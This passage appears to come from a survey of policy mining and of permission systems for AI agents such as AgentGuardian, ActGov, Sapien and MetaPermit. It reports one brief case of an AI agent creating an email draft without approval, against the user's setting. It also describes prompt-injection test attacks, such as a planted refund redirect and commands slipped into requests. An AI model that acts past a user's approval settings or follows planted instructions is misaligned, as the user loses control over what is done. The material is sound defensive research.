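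The program then tries to merge the two candidates by pooling their conditions. The merged rule would let the student read scores, and the log has no record of such access, so the program rejects the rule. Next, it simplifies each candidate by dropping conditions. The second candidate loses its restrictions to lecturers and to a single department, so it now covers everything the first does. The program deletes the first and is left with the original rule. With a longer log, it would have many candidates left and would pick the highest-scoring ones until they covered the whole log.

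The final rule lets the student read scores because the simplification step accepted the over-assignment that the merging step had rejected. That permission is correct in this example, but a university that let only lecturers read scores could have produced the same three log entries, and the program would then have made a false permit.

### The cost of an over-assignment

To compare candidate rules, the program gives each one a score:

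> quality = (newly covered log requests / size of the rule) × (1 − w × over-assignments / all requests the rule covers)

A rule's size is the number of attribute values, operations and relationships in it. The weight w sets the penalty for over-assignments. In their experiments, Xu and Stoller used w = 5c − 1.5, where c is the log's *completeness*, the share of all true permissions that appear in it at least once.

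The office log contains five of the eight requests that the manager would allow, so c is 0.625 and w is 1.625. The rule "read any folder" has a size of 1 and covers five requests, two of which are in the log. Its quality is 2/1 × (1 − 1.625 × 3/5), or 0.05. The last column of the table shows the results if the administrator guesses that the log is only 40% complete, which lowers w to 0.5.

| Rule | Requests covered | Of these, in the log | Size | Quality if c = 0.625 | Quality if c = 0.4 |
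|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read any folder | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0.05 | 1.40 |
| Read working folders | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Read or edit working folders | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Do anything in a working folder | 8 | 5 | 5 | 0.39 | 0.81 |

With the correct estimate, "read or edit working folders" scores highest. The formula treats the manager's refusal like any other missing request, so the lower estimate gives "read any folder" the highest score, which allows the agent to read the personnel files.

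The weight therefore works like an adjustable closed world assumption. If the administrator believes the log is complete, w is 3.5, and any rule gets a negative score if over-assignments make up more than two-sevenths of the permissions it grants. At 30% completeness the penalty disappears. An administrator can't determine a real log's true completeness from the log itself, but Xu and Stoller found that a rough estimate was enough in their tests. When the log was 80% complete, estimates between 70% and 90% changed the similarity between the mined and original policies by at most 0.04. Similarity here is the number of permissions that both policies grant divided by the number that at least one grants.

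These early results were good. Xu and Stoller generated logs from four handwritten case studies and a set of random policies. With logs that were 60% complete, the average similarity was 0.95, while a policy that copied the log would have scored 0.6. Less than 3% of the permissions in the mined policies were false permits. With complete logs, Xu and Stoller's program recovered all four case study policies exactly, while Progol scored between 0.37 and 0.93. Xu and Stoller considered anything below 90% completeness a severe stress test, but the real logs used in later work were far less complete.

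### Groups that never appear in the log

In 2018 Cotrini, Weghorn and Basin published Rhapsody, a miner for *sparse* logs, which they defined as logs containing less than 10% of all possible requests. Sparseness is a different measure from completeness. The office log contains 35% of the possible requests but 62.5% of the permitted ones, and for a real log only the first percentage is known.

Cotrini Jimenez (2019), in *Preventing privilege abuse using policy analysis and policy mining*, explains the method with an example of 48 employees who can all request the same permission. Most of the French employees have requested and received it, but no French technician has ever requested it. Standard confidence, which treats requests that nobody made as evidence against a rule, is 0.75 for "French employees" and 0.67 for "engineers". A miner that relies on confidence would select the first rule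 and give access to every French technician without any evidence from the log.

Rhapsody instead uses a measure called *reliability*, which also checks the groups within a rule:

> reliability of a rule = the lowest confidence among the rule and all its narrower versions that cover at least T requests

The rule for French employees has a narrower version for each of four jobs, with confidences of 1, 1, 1 and 0, so its reliability is 0. The rule for engineers has a narrower version for each country, with confidences of 1 and 0.5, so its reliability is 0.5. With T set to 4 and a minimum reliability K of 0.3, Rhapsody rejects the French rule and keeps the one for engineers.

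The program first lists every rule that covers at least T possible requests. It then removes rules whose reliability is below K and rules that cover a request denied in the log. Finally, it removes any rule that has a shorter equivalent. Cotrini Jimenez proves that the output contains exactly the rules that pass these tests. In the experiments, the best T was about 1% of all possible requests, and the best K was about the share of possible requests approved in the log.

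T determines when a request's absence from the log counts as evidence. If T is 1 and the attributes are detailed enough to single out each request, every unseen request forms a group with a confidence of 0, so Rhapsody permits only what the log contains, as FOIL did with closed world labelling. A larger T makes Rhapsody disregard single missing requests but not missing groups. If T is 2 in the office example, "read working folders" passes, but "read any folder except personnel" fails because the log contains no permission to read either of the two folders outside the working set (the budget and the archive).

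The manager would have allowed the agent to read both of those folders. Cotrini Jimenez deliberately accepts such false denials because false permits are harder to detect and more dangerous, and because members of a group that never appears in the log presumably make few requests for an administrator to correct. The second reason is weaker, since people may be missing from a log because the current system would refuse them. In the thesis's example, the organisation wants its American secretaries to have access, but the current system denies it and none of them appears in the log. An agent with a new task may also start making requests it never made before.

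In tests that included logs from Amazon and a Swiss university, Rhapsody's policies usually had a *true positive rate* (the share of approved requests held back for testing that a policy permits) above 80%. Xu and Stoller's miner had a rate close to zero on sparse logs, and it failed to finish within 24 hours on the university log. Its good results from 2014 depended on logs that contained most of the permissions.

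### What a 7% log supports

*The Next 700 Policy Miners* (Cotrini, Corinzia and colleagues, 2019) presents Unicorn, a general method for building miners for almost any policy language. The designer supplies a logical description of the language and an objective to minimise. The basic objective is the number of disagreements between the policy and the recorded permissions, plus a penalty for complexity. Each permission that the policy grants but the record lacks counts as one disagreement, so a more general rule must reduce the complexity penalty enough to offset the unrecorded permissions it grants.

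They tested the attribute-based version on four Amazon logs that contained about 7% of all possible requests. The mined policies permitted at least 40% of the held-back approved requests in every case and 80% in some. These rates were within 5% of Rhapsody's on the same logs. Rhapsody's higher overall figure came from a wider set of tests, including synthetic logs that contained about half of all possible requests.

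Cotrini and colleagues considered only policies with a *false positive rate*, the share of held-back denied requests that a policy permits, below 5%, so the low rate was a condition of the test, not a finding. The rate is also based on very few requests. In the real logs that Cotrini Jimenez studied, more than 95% of the requests had been approved. At that approval rate, if an organisation has 100,000 possible requests and its log contains 7,000 of them, fewer than 350 are denials. The false positive rate is calculated from some of those denials and doesn't measure how the policy treats the 93,000 requests that nobody made.

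The researchers therefore also measured *precision*, which treats every permission outside the log as a mistake. It penalises broad rules but can't distinguish a harmless over-assignment from a dangerous one. Cotrini and colleagues don't expect a miner to work out all permissions from such a log. An administrator has to review the result and decide about the groups the log barely covers.

### Permit rules, deny rules and the gap between them

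The miners described so far learn only permissions, and the engine denies everything else by default. *A Decision Tree Learning Approach for Mining Relationship-Based Access Control Policies* (Bui and Stoller, 2019) credits Iyer and Masoumzadeh with the first attribute-based miner that could also learn deny rules, published in 2018. A policy with both kinds of rule can record which refusals are based on evidence, but the engine still needs a default decision for requests that match neither kind.

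Suppose a miner learns three permit rules for the office: read any folder, edit working folders and share reports. It also learns two deny rules, one against doing anything in a confidential folder and one against deleting. If denials override permissions, these rules permit seven of the twenty requests and deny eight. The other five are in the gap: editing the budget or the archive, and sharing drafts, the budget or the archive. The manager would refuse all five, so default deny makes no errors in the gap and default permit makes five. Under either default, the rule against deleting causes one false denial, the deletion of drafts.

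A general deny rule can also apply to operations that didn't exist when the program learned it. When the office adds publishing, the rule about confidential folders protects the personnel folder under either default, as long as the rule covers every operation instead of listing the original four. No rule covers the other four publishing requests, so their outcome still depends on the default.

Learning deny rules requires logged refusals, and real logs contain few. Each of the two deny rules in the office generalises from a single refusal, and one of them is too broad. An overly broad deny rule may be harder to fix than a gap in the policy, because a permission added later fills the gap but doesn't override a deny rule.

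### Unknown attribute values

Missing values in the attribute table can also make a log hard to learn from. If nobody recorded a lecturer's courses, the miner can't tell whether a rule about teaching explains the lecturer's access. In Xu and Stoller's policy language, an unknown value fails every condition. Since the language has no negation, a missing value can only lead to a permission being withheld, unlike the missing facts that caused false permits in some policy engines.

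In 2020, Bui and Stoller proposed an alternative that avoids guessing. They learned rules in a three-valued logic, in which a condition on a missing attribute is unknown rather than true or false. However, this approach requires an extended policy language and doesn't help administrators repair their data, as Bui, Shabram and Matricia (2025) point out in *An Approach for Handling Missing Attribute Values in Attribute-Based Access Control*.

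Their newer method fills in the missing values before mining. It groups similar users and similar resources, then uses linear regression to find which attributes and relationships best predict permissions between the groups. If one of the five strongest predictors involves the missing attribute, the program uses that predictor to infer a value. Otherwise, it returns "not enough information".

In one example, the table lacks a lecturer's department and courses, but the lecturer can modify the gradebook for CS101. Other lecturers can modify the gradebooks of the courses they teach, so the program infers that this lecturer teaches CS101. None of the strongest predictors involves the department, so the program leaves it blank. The gap may not matter, since the rules probably don't need an attribute that predicts no permissions.

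Bui and colleagues deleted 3%, 6% and 9% of the values from two generated datasets, one for a university and one for project management. The program predicted about 85% of the missing values in the university data and 70% in the project data, and every prediction was correct. However, the permissions in both datasets followed the original rules perfectly, which real permissions rarely do. If the lecturer had stopped teaching CS101 but nobody had withdrawn access to the gradebook, the program would still infer that the lecturer taught the course. The teaching rule would then explain the access when a miner was run on the data, so the outdated permission would look justified.

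The method also assumes a full list of permissions and labels every absent one as false during the regression. With a sparse log, it would label many requests as false only because nobody had made them, so the predictors could reflect who asked for access rather than who was allowed it.

### Mined rules in plain language

Administrators can't correct a mined policy that they don't understand. In *Generation of Human Comprehensible Access Control Policies from Audit Logs*, Kumar, Sundaram and Sural (2026) describe LANTERN, a system that uses a language model to write code for reading an organisation's log files. A modified version of Xu and Stoller's seed-based algorithm then finds the rules, and the language model summarises them for managers. The managers' review matters because a log reflects the policy in use, including old settings and undocumented manual changes, so the mined rules may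 reproduce permissions that nobody intended.

On synthetic logs from an attribute-based system, the mined rules covered all the logged permissions once a log had about 600 to 800 entries. On logs from a simulated older system, which listed permitted users for each file, they covered 80% to 89% when there were 800 to 2,000 entries. The remaining permissions followed no pattern in the attributes. These figures measure only the share of logged permissions that the rules cover, so a rule that permits everything would also score 100%.

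Kumar and colleagues also gave logs directly to a language model and asked it for the rules. This worked reasonably well up to about 400 entries, but coverage fell sharply beyond 500, and with 5,000 entries the model produced no rules. The combined system processed 5,000 entries in under 20 seconds, using Gemini 2.5 Pro to write its summaries. Newer models have since surpassed Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the size limit for a model working alone may be out of date.

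A second language model compared the summaries with the formal rules and scored their average accuracy between 90.0% and 99.8%. The lowest score was for a policy with only three rules, because its summary wrongly merged two overlapping rules. A manager who approved that summary would have approved a different policy from the one the engine enforces. All the logs were synthetic and free of errors, and Kumar and colleagues expect noisy, incomplete logs to need extra preparation.

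## Permission policies learned for AI agents

Policy miners start from years of access logs, which a new AI agent doesn't have. Its developers can instead record what it does during a trial period. They can also use evidence that access logs don't contain, such as the documentation of the agent's tools, the text of each user's request, and attacks that succeeded in testing. Five recent systems use different parts of this evidence, and they treat new tools, new arguments and new sequences of calls very differently.

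### Learning from a staging period

AgentGuardian most closely resembles a policy miner. *AGENTGUARDIAN* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) describes a *staging period* in which users give the agent ordinary tasks while a monitor records its tool calls, their inputs and results, and the model's reasoning. The method assumes that nobody misuses the agent during this period, so it treats every recorded call as a positive example and has no negative examples. Administrators can remove rare inputs by hand or set a minimum frequency.

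The resulting policy includes a graph of tool sequences, with an arrow from one tool to another if the second directly followed the first in at least one recorded run. In the paper's example, a research agent lists the files in a folder, reads one or more of them and then searches the web. If the agent tries to search before reading a file, that call matches no path in the graph.

The other parts describe each tool's inputs and circumstances. AgentGuardian represents every recorded call as 150 numbers that describe the tool, its input, the model's reasoning, the result, and measurements such as length and duration. It groups calls with similar numbers. For each group, it finds the beginnings and endings that the inputs share and writes a *regular expression*, a pattern that matches all strings of a certain form. A language model merges these expressions into a smaller set. AgentGuardian also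 uses each group to set limits on length, duration and time of day. The research agent, for example, may read files only between 07:33 and 20:25.

AgentGuardian permits a call if the graph contains a path to it and the call fits the pattern and limits of at least one group. It reports any other call to the agent's model as a violation, and can shut the agent down in serious cases. The agent can therefore read a file it never read during staging if the file's name fits a pattern, but it can't use a new tool. In the office, every request to publish a folder would fail until the manager ran another staging period that included publishing.

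The graph can also block a new sequence of familiar tools, but it records only the tools' names. If the office agent normally reads a folder, edits a report and shares the report, the graph also lets it read the budget, copy the figures into a report and share that report. Only the patterns for each tool could prevent this.

Abaev and colleagues tested two applications, one that researches a topic and emails a summary, and one that diagnoses computer faults. For each, they used 60 benign samples to learn the policy, then tested it on 40 other benign samples and 10 violations. The violations included a folder outside the usual ones, malformed email addresses, and a complaint about a slow computer with an added command to list every user on the network.

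| | Research assistant | IT support | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| False permits | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 2 of 20 (0.10) |
| False denials | 5 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 8 of 80 (0.10) |
| Benign runs that failed through the agent's own mistake | 4 of 40 | 2 of 40 | 6 of 80 (0.075) |

Half of the false denials involved unusually long inputs or processing times, even though the test allowed up to twice the learned maximum. The rest involved legitimate sequences that had not occurred during the staging period. In the six runs in the last row, the GPT-4.1 agent invented file names or proposed irrelevant tools. Abaev and colleagues count these separately because AgentGuardian was right to block the calls. Still, 14 of the 80 harmless requests ended in a block. With the weaker GPT-4o mini, the agent's own mistakes caused 37 failed runs instead of 6.

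None of the false denials came from the text patterns. This is reassuring only if the patterns are strict, because a pattern that accepts everything never causes a false denial.

### Why ten samples gave a looser policy than sixty

Abaev and colleagues also generated policies from 10 and 30 samples. For the file-writing tool, the pattern from 10 samples accepted any text, while the one from 60 was much narrower. They had considered measuring the error rates of policies learned from small samples, but found this impractical because the patterns from 10 random samples matched almost every input.

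A bare permit list behaves the other way round, since fewer examples mean fewer permissions. The difference comes from how AgentGuardian generalises. Suppose the office agent wrote three files during staging:

```
drafts/letter-anna.txt
reports/sales-q1.csv
notes-monday.md
```

These names share no beginning or ending, so a single pattern that covers all three has to accept almost anything. A longer staging period would probably include several sales reports, which could form their own group with a pattern that accepts only names beginning "reports/sales-q" and ending ".csv". A tight pattern needs several examples of the same kind, and ten varied runs may not include enough.

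The procedure does not discourage overly broad patterns, because it has no negative examples that a catch-all pattern would wrongly match and no score that penalises patterns for being too general. The language model that merges the drafts must return a minimal set of patterns that covers every legitimate input, and a single catch-all pattern does that. Progol's score also favours broad rules when the log is short.

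In every case, AgentGuardian's default was to deny. With ten samples, this default never applied to the input text because the policy covered every input.

Another recorded run can only loosen the rest of the policy, by adding arrows to the graph or widening the limits within a given group. A policy learned from ten runs may therefore be too loose about file names and too strict about sequences. An administrator who sees many false denials could easily conclude, wrongly, that the whole policy is strict.

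Even a finished policy can contain a catch-all. Abaev and colleagues print one for the research agent's file-reading tool, which they describe as limiting the agent to text files in two folders, Cars and AI. Its pattern is:

```
\./(Cars/[^\s]*|AI/ai\-[^\s]*\-2025|[^\s]*)\.txt
```

The vertical bars separate three alternatives. The last matches any run of characters without a space, so the pattern also accepts `./personnel/salaries.txt`, and the two folder restrictions have no effect. An administrator could catch this by testing each pattern on inputs it should reject, which would supply the negative examples that the staging period lacks.

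### Rules refined against observed failures

*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses negative evidence. A language model drafts rules from tool specifications, harmless tasks and observed attacks. It then repeatedly revises them, using harmless tasks that fail to find rules that are too strict and attacks that succeed to find missing rules. Its instructions let it add restrictions in response to an attack, but never permissions. In the main tests, GPT-5.5 refined the rules over ten rounds with human review.

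ActGov's rules refer to *records*, which are properties with a fixed list of possible values, rather than to particular email addresses or files. One record gives the source of an argument, such as the user's request, a trusted file, text that an attacker may have planted, or the model's invention. A rule can therefore apply to an address that nobody has seen before, based on where it came from.

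The policy begins with a *task permission*, which allows only the tools and resources that the user's task requires. The default deny is itself a rule, which denies everything outside the task permission. The other rules only remove permissions or add conditions. Of the 19 that Zhang and colleagues list, 16 deny actions and three require approval or refer the action for review. One of the denials stops the agent from checking a bank balance before it pays a bill, unless the user's task requires the check.

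Because the records have finitely many values, a program called Z3 can check the rules before anyone uses them. For each safety requirement, it searches for a counterexample:

> record values r and a decision v such that the policy allows decision v for r, but v violates the requirement.

If Z3 finds a combination of record values that violates the requirement, the model has to repair the rules. If Z3 finds none, the requirement holds for every possible combination. The proof doesn't establish that the records are true, and a language model fills in some of them, including the source of an argument.

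Zhang and colleagues tested ActGov on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a newer benchmark of 60 open-ended tasks in shopping, GitHub and daily life. In AgentDyn, the agent often has to act on legitimate instructions that it finds along the way. These are the results with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the agent:

| Tasks | Policy | Harmless tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDyn | none | 76.7% | 8.6% |
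| AgentDyn | learned on AgentDyn | 60.0% | 0.7% |
| AgentDyn | learned on AgentDojo | 10.0% | 0% |
| AgentDojo | none | 87.8% | 6.1% |
| AgentDojo | learned on AgentDojo | 75.5% | 0% |
| AgentDojo | learned on AgentDyn | 22.4% | 0% |

With policies learned on the same benchmark, attack success stayed at or below 0.7% for all four models tested. Policies transferred to the other benchmark stopped every attack, but mainly because they blocked most of the agent's work. Their permissions had been learned from other kinds of task, so they denied many of the actions the agent needed to take.

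Having less training data also affected ActGov in the opposite way to AgentGuardian. Zhang and colleagues tested a version without human review and cut the training data from half to a quarter of the available examples. Task completion fell from 53.3% to 50.0%, and attack success stayed at 0.7%. With fewer harmless tasks, the model had less evidence for granting permissions, and because the record values were fixed, it could not write a catch-all text pattern.

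### A new policy for each task

Sapien (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a system developed mainly at Google, uses a language model to write a new policy for each task and needs no log. The model receives only the user's request and the tools' documentation, and it finishes before the agent starts work, so an attacker's text in an email or web page can't influence what it writes.

A Sapien policy describes permitted sequences of calls and can carry information from one call to the next. If the user asks the agent to pay an invoice from Acme, the policy can require the agent to read the list of invoices first, pay only Acme, and pay an amount that matches an invoice it has read. FORGE can also relate one call to earlier ones, but administrators write its rules in advance for all tasks.

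Some requests, such as "do the tasks on my to-do list", don't specify what the agent will have to do. Sapien then leaves a gap in the policy. After the agent has fetched the list, Sapien fills the gap by generating a policy for the tasks on it. The list in effect becomes part of the user's request, so anyone who can edit it can also change what the policy permits.

Sapien denies every call that doesn't continue a permitted sequence, but it allows any value for an argument that the policy doesn't mention. In one AgentDojo case, the language model restricted a parameter under the wrong name. This left the real parameter unrestricted, even though the policy denied every other tool.

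When Sapien denies a call, it returns the argument that failed and the code of the condition that the argument didn't meet. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 long tasks with more than 600 tools, the agent resolved 84% of 233 denials within one retry. It did worse on AgentDojo, where only 17 of 54 denials led to a permitted call. Most of those denials blocked the one change that the task required, such as a new payment amount, so the agent had no other way to complete the task. The policy's author sometimes guesses wrongly about data it hasn't seen. For example, one policy required the name "London Luxury Hotel", but the database contained "London Luxury".

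Such mistakes were uncommon. Across four models, agents using Sapien completed one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks than unrestricted agents did, and their success rate on the full Toolathlon benchmark was within 4% of the unrestricted rate. The extra work increased the average time for a Toolathlon task from 548 to 679 seconds.

Tiffany and colleagues measured security by assuming that an attacker fully controlled the agent and checking whether the policy allowed any sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. Sapien ruled out 93% to 95% of 949 attacks on AgentDojo and 65% of 212 attacks on Toolathlon. A simple list of permitted tools, also generated for each task, ruled out 83% to 87% on AgentDojo and 32% on Toolathlon. These figures are not comparable with ActGov's attack rates, which also depend on whether the agent follows the planted instruction.

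Most of the remaining attacks used the content of a permitted call, such as the body of an email the user had asked the agent to send.

More precise rules also allowed some actions that a tool list blocked. In one task involving an emailed to-do list, the tool-list generator blocked the email tool entirely because of the risk of leaks, so the agent failed when the to-do list required a reply. Sapien allowed the agent to email only the sender of the to-do list.

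### Covering new tools with shared attributes

Another way to deal with a new tool is to write rules about properties that every tool call has. In Ma, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *MetaPermit*, a language model answers five questions about each call that the agent proposes:

| Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| Does the user expect an action? | yes, no |
| How clear is the user's goal? | clear, ambiguous, incomprehensible |
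| How great is the risk? | high, low |
| How does the tool serve the goal? | directly, as a prerequisite, as optional support, not at all |
| Do the arguments fit the request? | yes, no |

An ordered list of rules turns the answers into a decision. It denies the call if the user expects no action, if the goal is incomprehensible, or if the tool or its arguments don't fit the request. It also denies high-risk calls when the goal is ambiguous or the tool only provides optional support. Further rules permit the other calls, and a final rule denies any call that no earlier rule matches.

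However, the earlier rules cover all 2 × 3 × 2 × 4 × 2 = 96 possible combinations of answers to the five questions, permitting 8 and denying 88. If the model's output is unreadable, MetaPermit substitutes the most suspicious answers and denies the call. A call to a newly installed tool also gets five answers and a decision, so every tool call is covered.

Suppose the manager in the office example asks the agent to publish the reports folder, and no rule mentions publishing. The risk is high, but the goal is clear, the tool serves it directly and the argument fits the request, so MetaPermit correctly permits the call. If a planted instruction then leads the agent to try to publish the personnel folder, MetaPermit correctly denies the call because the argument doesn't fit the manager's request.

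But if an employee asks the agent to publish the personnel folder, the answers are the same as for the manager's request, so MetaPermit permits the action. Its rules test whether the user requested an action, not whether the user had the right to request it. In effect, the target predicate has changed from "permitted" to "requested". The same is true of Sapien. Tiffany and colleagues explicitly leave harmful requests to other safeguards. An office that used either system would still need a policy on what each person may ask for.

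Ma and colleagues tested MetaPermit on 7,545 attack cases from AgentDojo and AgentDyn with each of two models. With Qwen3-235B, MetaPermit reduced attack success from 26.5% to zero, but the share of user tasks completed also fell, from 62.4% to 50.1%. With MiniMax-M2.7, attack success fell from 2.85% to 0.08% and task completion from 62.8% to 53.9%. In the six cases that make up the 0.08%, the model repeated the attacker's text in its reasoning but carried out no harmful call.

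Most of the drop in task completion was on AgentDyn. With Qwen3-235B, completion fell from 45% to 9% on shopping tasks, from 61% to 15% on daily-life tasks and from 69% to 19% on GitHub tasks. Ma and colleagues had derived the five attributes from AgentDojo's tasks. AgentDyn's tasks more often require an address or instruction that the agent finds while working, and the model probably classified many of the resulting arguments as not fitting the user's request. MetaPermit covered all of these calls but wrongly denied many of them.

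The answers also vary between runs. Ma and colleagues submitted 50 calls 20 times each, with identical inputs. All five answers stayed the same for only 6% of the calls, and the final decision stayed the same for 42%. A model that decided directly whether to permit each call was consistent for 32%. The fixed rules make decisions more consistent because different answers can lead to the same decision.

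Like Sapien, MetaPermit explains its denials. In a test on 70 cases chosen because they involved denials, agents went on to complete half of the affected tasks when they received an explanation, and about a third when they were told only that the call had been refused.

### Predicting a user's own decisions

The manager's recorded past decisions are also evidence. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether a user would let an agent share a piece of personal data with a particular tool. They showed 205 participants scenarios from eight areas of life, including travel, health and finance. For each piece of data, participants chose to always share it, share it this time, withhold it this time or never share it.

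Wu and colleagues used only the "always" and "never" answers, which gave them 7,563 decisions from 181 people. They combined *collaborative filtering*, which predicts a person's choice from the choices of similar people, with a language model given the user's earlier decisions. Collaborative filtering can't make predictions about a kind of data that nobody has decided on, but the language model can, because it is also given the name of the data and the user's request.

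The combined method predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly. It would have shared 15.2% of the items users wanted to withhold and withheld 14.8% of those they wanted to share. Users allowed 5,244 of the 7,563 requests, so permitting everything would have been right 69.3% of the time. Without any of the user's own decisions, the method was right only 66.9% of the time. Decisions from one to four earlier scenarios raised this to 77.7%.

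Each prediction has a confidence score, and an administrator can limit the method's coverage to predictions that score above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.91, accuracy rose to 94.4%, but the method decided only 25.9% of requests, leaving the other three-quarters to be decided by other means.

An accurate prediction can also be a poor permission, because the method learns users' mistakes along with their preferences. When participants wrongly believed that a task needed a piece of data, they shared it about 78% of the time. The method was also too restrictive with some sensitive data, such as payment details, which it would have withheld in 87.5% of the cases where users were willing to share them.

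### Where each system draws the boundary

| System | Evidence | Form of the policy | New tool | New argument | New sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentGuardian | benign runs | text patterns, limits and a graph | deny | permit if it fits a learned pattern and limits | deny unless the graph contains the path |
| ActGov | tool specifications, harmless tasks, attacks | rules about fixed records | deny unless the task permission includes it | depends on its source and purpose | no fixed order, but some rules check earlier steps |
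| Sapien | the user's request and tool documentation | permitted sequences for one task | permit if the generated policy includes it | permit unless the policy restricts it | deny unless the policy allows it |
| MetaPermit | AgentDojo tasks, from which its designers chose the attributes | fixed rules about five attributes | decide from the five answers | depends on whether it fits the request | judge each call separately |
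| Wu and colleagues | users' past decisions | a prediction with a confidence score | predict from similar decisions | predict from similar decisions | not considered |

AgentGuardian's permission boundary changes only when someone records more runs and regenerates the policy. ActGov's rules stay fixed after testing, but the task permission changes with each request. Sapien redraws the whole boundary for every task. MetaPermit's rules cover every valid call, and it relies on the description of each call to separate good actions from bad ones.

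### When the description of an action is wrong

The systems also differ in how long a mistake lasts. AgentGuardian checks mostly plain facts, such as a tool's name and the text of its input. Its serious errors are in the patterns and affect every later call, but an administrator can read and correct them. A mistake in a Sapien policy affects a single task. ActGov and MetaPermit use a language model to describe actions as the agent works, so the model can describe one call correctly and the next wrongly under the same rules.

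Suppose the model in ActGov records an attacker's address as one the user supplied. The rule against untrusted addresses then does not apply, and the message may go out if the task allows email. Z3's proof remains valid because it covers what the policy does with the recorded value. If the model instead records a user-supplied address as untrusted, the policy blocks a message the user wanted to send.

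MetaPermit can be just as sensitive to a single answer. In an example from Ma and colleagues, Alice asks her agent to refund $1,500 to Bob, and an attacker named Eve writes a note instructing the agent to send her the money. Both transfers use the right tool for a clear, high-risk goal. They differ only in whether the arguments fit Alice's request, so a wrong answer on that point would be enough for the agent to pay Eve.

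Ma and colleagues tested this kind of error by giving the model 95 malicious calls together with text designed to produce permissive answers. MetaPermit denied all of them, but in 94 cases the model also judged that the tool itself didn't serve the user's goal, so only one denial depended on another check. AgentDojo's banking tasks are a better test because an attacker can often use the same payment tool as the user. With Qwen3-235B, attacks on those tasks succeeded 36% of the time without a defence and never with MetaPermit.

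ActGov, Sapien and MetaPermit assume that the tools' descriptions are accurate. Zhou and Zhang propose *effect contracts*, which list the resources a tool may access, the data it may send, the recipients, and the changes it may make elsewhere. The engine may refuse harmless calls if a contract lists effects the tool can't produce, and it may permit harmful calls if the contract omits effects the tool can produce. The office has no past runs of a new tool to compare with the description, so its decisions depend on whoever wrote it.

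## Asking or abstaining when no rule applies

When no rule matches an action, such as the office agent's request to publish a folder, the policy engine can *abstain*. It then returns neither permit nor deny and passes the decision to a language model or a person.

However many judges a system consults, it needs a fixed default for requests that none of them answers. Suppose the manager again vouches only for the log's record of editing and sharing, and the engine asks about the eleven other requests the log leaves open: reading the budget and the archive, deleting anything except reports, and publishing any of the five folders. The manager would allow four of these and refuse seven. If the questions arrive at night and get no reply, denying them all produces four false denials, while permitting them all produces seven false permits. A model acting as the judge can also fail to answer, for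 example when its confidence in its prediction of the user's decision falls below a threshold.

### Allow, ask and deny rules in deployed agents

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) surveyed 21 proposals for letting users control what their agents may do. They classified each by how users specify a policy, how the system derives its internal rules from the policy, and how it enforces them. Only three proposals enforce the policy by asking the user to judge actions as they come up. Two of these store each answer as a rule for later requests, and the third asks again on every query.

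Commercial agents rely much more on asking the user. Michael and Roesner tried five of them in May and June 2026, and four asked the user at least some of the time. The fifth, ChatGPT's agent mode, offered no permission settings for its remote browser. When the agents didn't ask, they tended to have a language model review actions, often with little explanation or control for the user. A model may even review actions that the user has chosen to approve personally. The Claude chatbot once created an email draft without asking, although the user had set that action to "Needs approval". Michael and Roesner reproduced this behavior at least three times and reported it to Anthropic.

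Whether an agent asks can depend on the order in which the engine checks its rules. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, according to Anthropic, and a narrow rule has no priority over a broad one. Docker's agent software checks deny, then allow, then ask, according to Docker's *Permissions*. Suppose the manager allows sharing reports and adds a rule to ask before sharing any folder. Under Claude Code's order, the agent asks even before sharing reports, while under Docker's it shares them without asking. If the manager instead allows sharing any folder and adds a rule to ask before sharing personnel, the agent still asks about personnel under Claude Code's order. Under Docker's order, the broad allow rule matches first, so the agent shares the personnel folder, including the salaries, without asking.

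In Docker's software, a *safety mode* determines what happens to any call that no rule matches. The engine first labels the call safe, destructive or unknown. Safe calls include listed commands such as `ls`, which shows the files in a folder, and tools with a read-only annotation.

| Mode | Safe call | Destructive call | Unknown call |
|---|---|---|---|
| strict | ask | ask | ask |
| balanced | allow | ask | ask |
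| restricted | allow | deny | deny |
| autonomous | allow | allow | allow |

A publishing tool with no annotation would count as unknown, so the same request could get any of the three possible answers, depending on which of the four modes is in use. A tool wrongly annotated as read-only would run without a confirmation prompt in every mode except strict. Docker warns that these permissions help prevent accidents but are not a security boundary.

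Claude Code also has a built-in list of read-only commands that it runs without asking, so an action that no user rule mentions doesn't always lead to a prompt. In manual mode, it asks about any command that it can't fully parse or that is longer than 10,000 characters.

Agents that run overnight have nobody to ask. Docker recommends the restricted mode for such runs. The agent framework AgentScope has a DONT_ASK mode that denies any call it would otherwise ask about, like the dontAsk mode in Anthropic's developer kit. Anthropic notes that even in the kit's default mode, a call that needs approval fails unless a rule, a hook or a function supplied by the developer approves it. All three systems thus deny by default when they can't reach anyone, unless someone has chosen a mode that allows everything.

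### Asking about files while a command waits

Asking for approval helps only if the user can tell what they would be approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026) collects 290 public reports of coding agents that damaged or leaked files, or could have. In 80 reports, the user had switched approvals off or let the agent approve its own actions. In 31, the approval prompt showed a command but not its effects. For instance, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code that file contains.

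Their system, YoloFS, asks about files instead of commands. It is a file system that sits between the agent and the disk, so it sees each file that a command tries to open. Each path has one of five policies:

- *allow* permits reading, writing and running the file.
- *read-only* permits reading and running it, and denies writing.
- *write-ask* permits reading and running it, and asks before writing.
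- *ask* asks about reading and writing.
- *deny* blocks everything.

A path without its own policy inherits the policy of the nearest folder above it that has one. If the manager sets the shared drive to ask and its reports folder to allow, a new folder at the top level of the drive starts with ask, and a new folder inside reports starts with allow. Every path therefore has a policy, but which policy a new folder gets depends on where someone creates it.

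When a command reaches a path marked "ask", YoloFS pauses that part of the command and shows the user the path, the operation and the name of the program. Once the user answers, the command continues or receives a refusal, so the agent doesn't have to start again. If the user doesn't answer in time, YoloFS denies the access. Users can turn an answer into a lasting rule from the same prompt. The agent can't answer the prompt or change the rules.

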